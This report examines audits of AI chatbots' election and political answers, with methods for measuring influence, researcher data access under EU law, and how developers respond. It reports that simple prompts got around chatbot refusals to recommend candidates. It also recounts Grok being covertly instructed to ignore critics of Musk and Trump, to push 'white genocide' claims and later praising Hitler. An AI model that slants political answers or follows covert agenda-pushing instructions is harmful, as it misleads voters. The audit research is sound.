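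Other watchdogs tested chatbots on the practical information voters need. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think-tank that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six companies' default consumer models. ISD reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 12% of the answers could have seriously misled voters, and another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

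The study by Innovating for the Public Good, which uncovered the wrong Michigan deadlines, found fewer dangerous answers. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still refining them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a much worse result from Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Their answers about elections failed 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

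Depending on the audit, then, the share of bad election answers is 6%, 12%, 36% or 90%. The 90% is less alarming than it sounds, because an answer failed if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Suppose 36% of answers contain an error, 60% fail on bias and 60% fail on sources, all independently of one another. The share that fails at least one test is

1 − 0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90

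The questions differed too. Forum AI asked about subjects such as politics and foreign affairs, while many of the watchdogs' questions had an official answer that a chatbot could look up. Where the two watchdogs' audits overlap, they agree fairly well. In the Innovating for the Public Good study, Claude was wrong or out of date on about one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten. ISD also ranked OpenAI's model well ahead of Anthropic's. Because the two groups used separate questions and graders, their agreement on the order is better evidence than either percentage.

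Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked a much blunter question in its October 2026 study. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* quotes the prompt, which asked whom to vote for in a given race and ordered the model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The models agreed in fewer than 10% of nearly 500 races, but this adds little to those results, since two models with those preferences could have agreed in at most 11% of two-party contests.

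Bot Mutiny reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The prompt gave no information about the voter, so it had no right answer, but a model guessing what a typical local voter would want might have followed the district's politics.

### Researchers and public bodies

Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice that chatbots give. It used the established Dutch online voting guides to create profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties, so each question had a right answer. It then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat which party suited each voter. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' top recommendation was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Some other parties hardly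 ever came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs exactly.

These chatbots served voters between the two favoured parties worst. An auditor who averaged the results from left to right might still have called the chatbots balanced, because the two parties sit on opposite sides. The test does not show why the chatbots favoured them, though the training data may have included more text about the most prominent parties. It also provides little evidence of how chatbots respond to voters who mention only one or two of their views.

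The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a similar finding from Denmark. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several models a candidate test that the news outlet Altinget had written for the country's 2022 election, and the models came out at or to the left of the political centre. Brandl said the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice. As with other questionnaires meant for people, the models' answers may not predict what they would say in ordinary use.

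The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta created to review its content decisions, studied whom AI systems will criticise (Associated Press report in ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, 2026). As a user in Australia, the Board gave ten models seven requests, including ones for critical pamphlets and limericks. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the US than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Thailand and Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III, but refused to write one against the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince.

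The Board warned that models could carry a government's speech restrictions into free countries. It could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models had absorbed biases from their training data or that companies were avoiding legal risk. The Board made only seven requests, all in English, which is too few to establish what the models will say. In a separate study published in Nature in May, American researchers found that the language of a question can affect the answer. ChatGPT told them in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots' answers.

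### Why the Post and Convovo disagree

Both audits found that OpenAI leans in the same direction, but their results for Grok differ. Grok gave left-only arguments slightly more often than right-only ones in the Post's test, but chose Republicans almost every time in Convovo's.

Part of the reason could be that the models were different. The Post tested GPT-5.5 and the Grok of early summer, while Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. xAI may have changed Grok's politics in between, but neither audit can show whether it did, since neither ran its questions on the other's version. A product can also change during an audit. While States United was testing Google's AI, Google began replacing some of its written summaries with lists of links.

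But auditors can also reach opposite results for the same version of a model. Vetto, a company that publishes its own benchmarks, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last of five with a pass rate of 30%, while Grok 4.3 came first with 72%. A model can evidently present both sides in a 30-word reply and still fail to stay neutral through a long conversation.

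Question wording probably matters more for the difference in the Grok results, because the Post asked about policies and Convovo asked about people. A model whose answers favor lower taxes might still reject a Republican in a scandal, and Parikh found Grok more likely to pick a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy.

Forcing a choice also hides how strong a preference is. Imagine a score for how much a model prefers the Democrat in each race, where zero means no preference. If the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the model will pick the Democrat in this share of races:

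share = Φ(μ / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the share reaches 97% when μ is 1.88 times σ. On a 100-point scale, that could mean an average preference of 18.8 points with a standard deviation of 10, or 1.88 points with a standard deviation of 1. Convovo's result therefore shows that GPT's preference is consistent across races, but it could be slight. The Post's word limit has a different effect. The model can still mention both sides, but it has to leave out most of what it might have said about either.

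In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) gave chatbots a standard forced-choice political questionnaire, compared their language with that of members of Congress, examined their policy recommendations, and scored their tone towards public figures. On each of the four measures, most chatbots leaned left. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single score, although the models he tested are now old.

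The best clue about Grok comes from its web searches. In Convovo's main test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the social network X in 41%. GPT relied more than Grok on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok searched more for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for their positions on healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democratic candidate.

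At the request of the technology news site TechCrunch, Parikh reran 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. An audit without web search could therefore miss Grok's Republican lean.

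His conclusion is well supported for GPT but less so for Grok. Without search, Grok mostly stopped answering, and three answers are too few to show which way it would lean. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* also reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If those tokens included instructions about which sources to trust, they may have caused some of the lean.

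Both audits used APIs, so the difference between an API and a consumer app doesn't explain this disagreement, though it does affect what either result means for the public.

### Does the app behave differently?

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an API and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo had itself found that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to recommend a vote when asked directly. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals, and that the apps' choices then largely matched his earlier results. He was more concerned about broader conversations, in which people ask which issues matter or who has the strongest record on them.

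Some voters do ask chatbots for help choosing candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who, faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best fitted his values.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how 160 users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension just before the election. The extension sent questions through each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told whether memory had been on, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

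OpenAI was largely right about recommendations. The judges found only two recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, although these were ordinary requests that did not try to get around the safeguards. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed.

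ChatGPT's restraint weakened after the election. About a week later, the team used 167 users' accounts to ask ChatGPT whom the user should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a best match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of those 34 answers came with memory off. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the question's past tense.

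ChatGPT's sources also changed after the election. In the Princeton audit, it cited Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles official voting information, in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice before the election and in none afterwards. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), which describes the companies' policies but does not test them, records that OpenAI worked with Democracy Works. Removing that source may have made ChatGPT less restrained, but the two changes could also have happened separately.

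ChatGPT's choice of candidates does not prove that it prefers Democrats. If a voter cares most about childcare and the Democrat has promised more money for it, the Democrat may be the better match. Answers to a set of news questions averaged about −0.9 in both rounds, which suggests that the app leans towards Democrats even when it recommends nobody. But the judges were themselves AI systems, one of them from OpenAI, and they may have treated accurate bad news about a Republican administration as slant. The team also calls its analysis preliminary.

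So OpenAI's objection rules out one reading of Convovo's result, that ChatGPT tells ordinary users to vote for Democrats. The preference Convovo found could still influence answers that stop short of a recommendation. MIT researchers studying election answers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy.

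None of these audits measured whether anyone believed an answer or voted differently because of it. A voter may not open the partisan site that a chatbot cites, or may already agree with it.

| Audit | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news answers | In 2025, four assistants often mishandled news in many countries | How often today's models do so, and whether readers came away misinformed |
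| Washington Post, political slant | GPT-5.5 gave far more one-sided short answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro | How Claude compares with Grok, and what longer answers contain |
| NewsGuard, false claims | Chatbots repeat some known falsehoods when testers raise them | How often users meet such claims, and whether they accept them |
| NewsGuard, election sources | Chatbots cite partisan sites without naming their politics | How often ordinary questions lead there, and whether anyone trusts the sites |
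| ISD and Innovating for the Public Good | Some voting information is wrong, and OpenAI's did better than Anthropic's | Whether anyone missed a deadline because of it |
| Forum AI, election answers | Few answers met all of its standards at once | How serious the typical failure was |
| Convovo, choice of candidates | Two models had consistent and opposite preferences when forced to choose | How strong the preferences are, and what they do in normal conversation |
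| Dutch data protection authority | Four chatbots matched many voters to the wrong party | Whether voters followed the advice |
| Oversight Board, political criticism | Models refuse more often when the target is a restrictive government | Why they refuse, and whether people give up or write the criticism themselves |
| CITP Blog, real accounts | ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate before the vote and did so more often afterwards | Why it changed, and whether small differences in emphasis move voters |

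## How can outsiders learn what AI does to people's beliefs?

An output audit records a chatbot's answers but doesn't measure how they affect readers' beliefs, which depends on more than whether the answers are slanted. A chatbot that leans towards the property tax cap changes little if its only readers already support the cap. A balanced one could change the minds of thousands of voters who had heard only the campaign's side.

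To measure an AI system's influence, researchers have to compare what people believe with what they would have believed without the system, or with a different version of it. Laboratory experiments make that comparison for a single conversation on an assigned topic. Other study designs come closer to ordinary use, in which people choose their own questions over weeks or months.

### Deciding by lot who uses the chatbot

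Researchers could recruit voters two months before a vote on a tax cap, pay a randomly chosen half to give up chatbots for six weeks, and then ask everyone's opinion of the cap. Because chance decided who stopped, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from giving up chatbots. The result compares chatbots with whatever people used instead, which might be a local newspaper or nothing. To find out whether one version of a chatbot influences people more than another, researchers would have to assign the versions at random.

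For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They found that most effects on political attitudes were close to zero. Fang, Liu and colleagues studied chatbot use over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigning 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness and dependence, but researchers could use the same design to track opinions, for example about taxes.

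Noncompliance can spoil an experiment that asks people to stop using a chatbot. Some will keep using it at work, and heavy users may drop out rather than give it up. Those who do stop will still read posts that their neighbours wrote with AI, so the experiment misses part of the collective effect.

Size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose opinions of the cap, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25. By the 5% and 80% standard used for the audits, the number of people needed in each group to detect a one-point difference is:

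n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800

Detecting a five-point difference would take only 392 people per group, which is why experiments with deliberately persuasive chatbots can be much smaller. But a one-point shift can matter in a close vote, because it moves about 1.6% of people across the midpoint if opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask people about the cap before the experiment as well as afterwards, because most of the differences between people's answers were there from the start. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the researchers can multiply the required sample size of 9,800 by 1 − 0.8², which gives about 3,500. But if only 60% of those told to stop do so, the average difference shrinks to 0.6 points, and the researchers must divide 3,500 by 0.6², which brings the required sample size back to about 9,800.

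Assuming $30 per person to cover several surveys, a study with 19,600 participants would cost $588,000, plus any payments for giving up the chatbot. Most research groups could afford this only by sharing a panel, where one organisation recruits the participants and many teams add their own questions. An American programme, Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, already runs researchers' short experiments on a representative panel for free.

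### Following people who share their conversations

In a panel study, researchers survey the same people several times and let them choose which AI tools to use, if any. If participants also donate their chat histories, the researchers can see what each person asked, what the chatbot answered and whether that person's views changed afterwards. Unlike an output audit, such a study could show, for example, that 300 of 3,000 panel members asked about the tax cap and that most of those 300 only wanted the date of the vote.

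A panel is much weaker at showing causes. Suppose the 300 moved three points further towards the cap than everyone else. The chatbot may have persuaded them, or a campaigner may have won them over at the door and left them curious enough to ask a chatbot. Comparing each person with herself at an earlier date removes the influence of lasting traits, such as her party, but not of events like the campaigner's visit.

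Donors may also be unrepresentative of users in general. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected a million ChatGPT conversations by offering free access to anyone who agreed to share their transcripts. The project shows that people will share a lot of data, but those who accept such an offer may differ from people who pay for a private account. Donors may also delete embarrassing conversations before sharing the rest. And if someone donates a chat about her husband's illness, it exposes him even though he never agreed to take part. Software on the donor's device can reduce that risk by selecting only the conversations relevant to the study and removing names before anything is shared.

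### Waiting for the system to change

Companies sometimes create an experiment by accident. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot in June and the new version becomes noticeably kinder to the tax cap. Researchers who already have a panel can compare its users with people who use a rival product. If support rises from 48 to 51 among users of the updated chatbot, and from 47 to 48 among the rival's users, the estimated effect is:

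(51 − 48) − (48 − 47) = 2 points

This comparison estimates the effect of the update, not of using a chatbot in general. It assumes that both groups' beliefs would have changed by the same amount without the update. A story in a newspaper that one group reads more would break that assumption, as would users switching products because of the update.

Only a minority of users ask about any given issue, which dilutes the effect on average opinion. If the update moved the people who asked about the cap by five points, but only a tenth of users asked, average opinion would move by half a point. A simple comparison would need 39,200 people per group to detect that change.

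The rise in GPT-5's refusals of abortion articles lasted about a week, which is too short to set up a survey. Panels, like the monitoring of answers, therefore have to be running already, and researchers need to know when the company changed something.

Government bans give researchers a clearer date for comparing before and after. When Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on Italian programmers. The programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while Italians' use of tools to get around internet blocks rose. A study of political opinion would have the same problem, because people could keep using the chatbot during a ban.

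### Which influence is good?

Finding that a chatbot moved opinion by two points does not show whether it informed voters or merely pushed them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the shift with the changes seen in deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

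The team took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They gave each of 4,088 Americans one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had instructions to act as a discussion partner, and the rest chatted about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

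Average opinion tended to shift the way it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities. Individual answers on the political proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts changes in either direction and includes the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice, so it overstates how far the models persuaded people.

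The exception was the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test for it. Averages can hide differences like this one. If half of a group moves up by 12 points and half moves down by 8, the average rises by 2, just as it would if everybody moved up by 2.

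Deliberative polls are an imperfect yardstick because citizens can deliberate carefully and still be wrong. Experts choose what goes into the briefing papers, and if they leave out a good argument, a chatbot that supplies it will appear to be a bad influence. DeliberationBench acknowledges this and says developers should not train models to match the polls. Polls also go out of date, so DeliberationBench excludes immigration. Of its 65 proposals, 34 concern chatbots themselves, and nobody has held a deliberative poll on the county's tax cap. DeliberationBench is more useful for flagging possible problems than for certifying that a model's influence is good. For example, if a model moved opinion the opposite way from deliberation on an issue where its developer stood to make money, somebody should find out why.

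### The ladder of access

Outsiders can run some of these studies with only volunteers, but others require the company's help. The more outsiders see of real users, the more protection those users need.

| Access | Question it can answer | Privacy protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What does a user see? | Little for test accounts; consent and removal of names for donated chats |
| API | How does the model respond to thousands of controlled questions? | None for users, since auditors write the questions |
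| Change logs and system prompts | What did the company change, and when? | None for users, though the company may withhold security details |
| Usage data in a secure facility | What do different people ask, and what answers do they get? | Removal of identities, analysis inside the facility, a check on every result that leaves |
| Experiments run with the developer | Does changing the system change what people believe? | Informed consent, ethics review, limits on linking surveys to chats |

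The easiest improvement would be for AI companies to publish change logs for their systems, because these logs contain no user conversations. Anthropic already publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps.

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a paper from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), argues for giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI. It considers data donation, companies' transparency reports and direct access to chat logs. Data donation, in which users share their own chats, needs little cooperation from the company but yields an unrepresentative sample. Transparency reports can cover every user, but the company chooses which figures to publish. Direct access to chat logs avoids both problems but poses the greatest risk to privacy.

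A secure facility reduces that risk by bringing the researcher to the data. France has one, CASD. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that the committee overseeing access to French administrative data handles nearly 750 requests a year and covers 579 sources. Facilities can also add random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) recommends it for social media data. In a common version, the facility adds noise of average size 1/ε to a count, and one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the noise averages 10 and the factor is about 1.11. A count of 5,000 people who asked about the tax cap remains useful, while a count of 12 becomes almost meaningless, which is desirable if those 12 people live in one village and could be identified.

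The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) asks for less than CDT does. It calls on platforms to open data that is both public and influential, such as widely seen posts, and to permit independent collection. This suits social media better than chatbots, whose conversations are private, but it could also cover AI summaries that appear above the results of popular searches.

Experiments run with a company's cooperation give the best evidence about causes, but they also leave researchers most dependent on the company. Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election, including Allcott's. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news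 feed during the election period, so the "usual" feed that one experiment compared with a chronological feed was not the one people normally saw.

### Europe's right to data

In the European Union, researchers can demand some of this access by law. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two routes. Researchers can apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), or a national regulator can vet them and then request internal data on their behalf under Article 40(4). Both routes require the research to concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and civic debate.

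The public-data route opened in 2023, but X handled it badly. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no process for assessing applications for the first five months, later assigned three part-time employees to the work, and accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. The Commission ruled that companies may not charge for this access or reject applicants because they lack an affiliation or live outside the EU. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, reports that the Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and held that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking first.

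Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it sued too late. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) note that researchers can now sue where they are based. In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers scrape. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) doubts that X will keep this promise, and cites a tracker of applications in which X had granted no researcher direct access.

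The route for vetted researchers, open since October 2025, matters more for chatbots but has produced little so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May, all still under assessment. Most companies that must provide data through this route have their EU base in Ireland, so one regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the work. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written some time after February 2026, noted that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data.

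In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected request for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, waited almost four months, and failed five of seven conditions. They could not prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator could accept. They advise involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the beginning, but campaign groups and small newsrooms rarely have such staff. A wait of almost four months would by itself prevent researchers from studying a September change in a chatbot before a November vote.

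ChatGPT now falls under these rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine and has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million and calls it the first AI chatbot to be designated. It was still the only one in mid-October, when Peers (2026) updated his summary of the law, *Digital Services Act*. Some other AI features come under Article 40 because they belong to a designated service. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, applied in October 2025 for Google's data on how the AI summaries in Google Search affect traffic to other websites.

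The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT, because many conversations involve no web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function may count as one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, researchers might get access to a voter's question about the tax cap only if ChatGPT searched the web to answer it. It is also unclear whether an answer that ChatGPT writes for one person counts as publicly accessible. If it does, the scraping rule could protect European auditors who send ChatGPT questions automatically.

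Even successful applicants will have to check the data they receive, because the companies supply it. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, the Commission's Victor Alamercery suggested comparing the data with transparency reports, advertising archives and court documents. He also said that vetted researchers could ask for the results of tests that companies had run on their algorithms. Outsiders could then learn from a developer's own experiments, though a right to existing data does not let them require new experiments.

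### American terms of service and lawsuits

No US federal law gives researchers a comparable right, and a company's terms of service may forbid the methods they would use instead. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred users from automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks such a rule, or sue them.

A platform can block researchers even when its users agree to donate their data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political adverts they saw. Facebook said the extension violated its terms and put users' privacy at risk, although the volunteers had chosen to install it.

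X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 (*X Corp. v. CCDH*) after the campaign group reported on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of scraping posts and using another organisation's login to get more data, and claimed millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case under a California law against suits that aim to suppress speech, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. The ruling protects critics from paying damages for the effects of what they publish, but it did not make scraping lawful, and it came after eight months of litigation. Media Matters, another group that X sued in 2023, laid off staff the next year and blamed its legal battles.

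The risk of criminal charges looks smaller. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., found that researchers who planned to open fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination would not break the main US anti-hacking law just by violating the sites' terms. The same reasoning should help an auditor who opens accounts for ten invented landlords and ten invented teachers, but the company could still close the accounts.

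*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to let an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance or review suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. People might call themselves researchers to cover misuse, and the disclosure rules and outside review are meant to catch them.

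A safe harbour for research on epistemic power would have to cover findings such as a chatbot favouring the tax cap, which is neither a security flaw nor dangerous content. A company can also withdraw its safe harbour the next time it changes its terms of service, whereas one set in law would last longer. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first proposed in 2021, would protect researchers who use privacy safeguards when collecting public platform data. Neither kind of safe harbour would give anyone access to chat logs.

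### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to guard those logs. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and removing names may not hide who they are. In 2006 AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users for research, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon used the searches of user 4417749 to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Restricting access to academics would not guarantee privacy either, since the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from a Cambridge University researcher's Facebook app.

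Google made the privacy argument in April 2026, when the Commission proposed that it share search data with rival companies. The Insider's *Еврокомиссия потребовала от Google делиться поисковыми данными с конкурентами* quotes Google's lawyer Clare Kelly, who said people trusted the company with their most sensitive questions about health, family and money. A researcher who works inside a secure facility and leaves with a table of averages poses a much smaller risk than those rivals, who would have taken the data away. OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT used software to classify messages so that its researchers did not have to read them, and outsiders could do the same.

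Burnat and Davidson found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted researchers' access between 2018 and 2024 while letting commercial partners keep extensive access. AI developers may behave differently from these social media companies. But a developer that lets business partners handle conversations would find it hard to argue that no safeguard could make it safe to share them with a university.

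Article 40 allows a company to ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or other confidential information, or weaken its security, if the company proposes another way to give researchers what they need. These concerns are fair for safety filters, since anyone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can evade it. They are less convincing for system prompts, which both xAI and Anthropic have published. A rival would learn very little from a log giving only the date and purpose of each prompt change, but researchers could use it to decide which weeks to compare.

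## What makes a developer change its system?

Research findings do not change an AI system by themselves. If researchers proved that a chatbot regularly leaves the county's cost estimate out of its answers about the property tax cap, the chatbot would keep omitting it until someone at the company changed the training, the system prompt or the search tool. Outsiders can push the company to make such changes through publicity, purchasing decisions and the law. The law is the most forceful of these, but also the easiest to abuse.

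### From a finding to a remedy

Say the teachers' union finds that the chatbot omits the estimate from 70% of its answers. The taxpayers' association repeats the test with its own questions, so the company can't blame the result on the union's wording or politics. The two groups send the company their evidence and a deadline to reply. A newspaper publishes the finding and the reply, the company adjusts its search tool, and the groups test the chatbot again.

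| Step | Who is best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Researchers and watchdogs that monitor systems regularly | They have older answers to compare with new ones |
| Replication | An auditor with different politics or methods | Its agreement is hard to dismiss as bias |
| Developer's reply | The original auditor, dealing with the company's engineers | Together they can compare versions, settings and prompts |
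| Publication | Journalists | They reach the public and can check the company's story with insiders |
| Remedy | The developer, under pressure from public buyers or regulators if publicity fails | Only the developer can change the system, but others can make inaction costly |
| Re-test | The original auditor and another with unpublished questions | They can tell a general repair from a patch |

The company's reply matters because outsiders can be wrong, and the company may raise a fair question, as Anthropic did about the API after the Michigan test. How long a company gets before publication should depend on the fault. Security researchers often allow 90 days before they publish a software flaw, because publication helps attackers. If a system gives the wrong voter registration deadline, voters need the correction before the real deadline passes, so a day or two is long enough. If its answers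 about taxes are slanted, publication can wait a few weeks while engineers look for the cause.

Companies sometimes fix very little. In autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, the predecessor of Copilot, about elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. Microsoft promised to deal with the problems, but a month later a new sample showed little overall improvement. By the following year, Copilot was refusing most election questions in one English-language test, so a re-test should count refusals as well as errors.

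It also needs enough answers. If auditors find no failures in *n* independent answers, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hundred clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and it takes 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. If the auditors ask only questions they have already published, even 1,000 clean answers may show only that the company has fixed its system's answers to those questions.

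### What publicity achieved with Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts publicly on X, which made its failures in 2025 unusually easy to see. In February, users who opened its displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person who made the change bypassed the company's review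 process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anyone on X could see that Grok was giving these answers, but not who had changed the prompt or why. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not identify the person. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to print what it said was the altered instruction, but chatbots can invent such text, so the output needed confirmation. Reports also differ on whether the same change explains why Grok questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company blamed the change, while The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025)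 reports that xAI had not clarified the connection.

The published prompts gave outsiders limited help in July. Early that month xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Reporters found the new line in the public file, and xAI soon deleted it, so the line looked like the cause.

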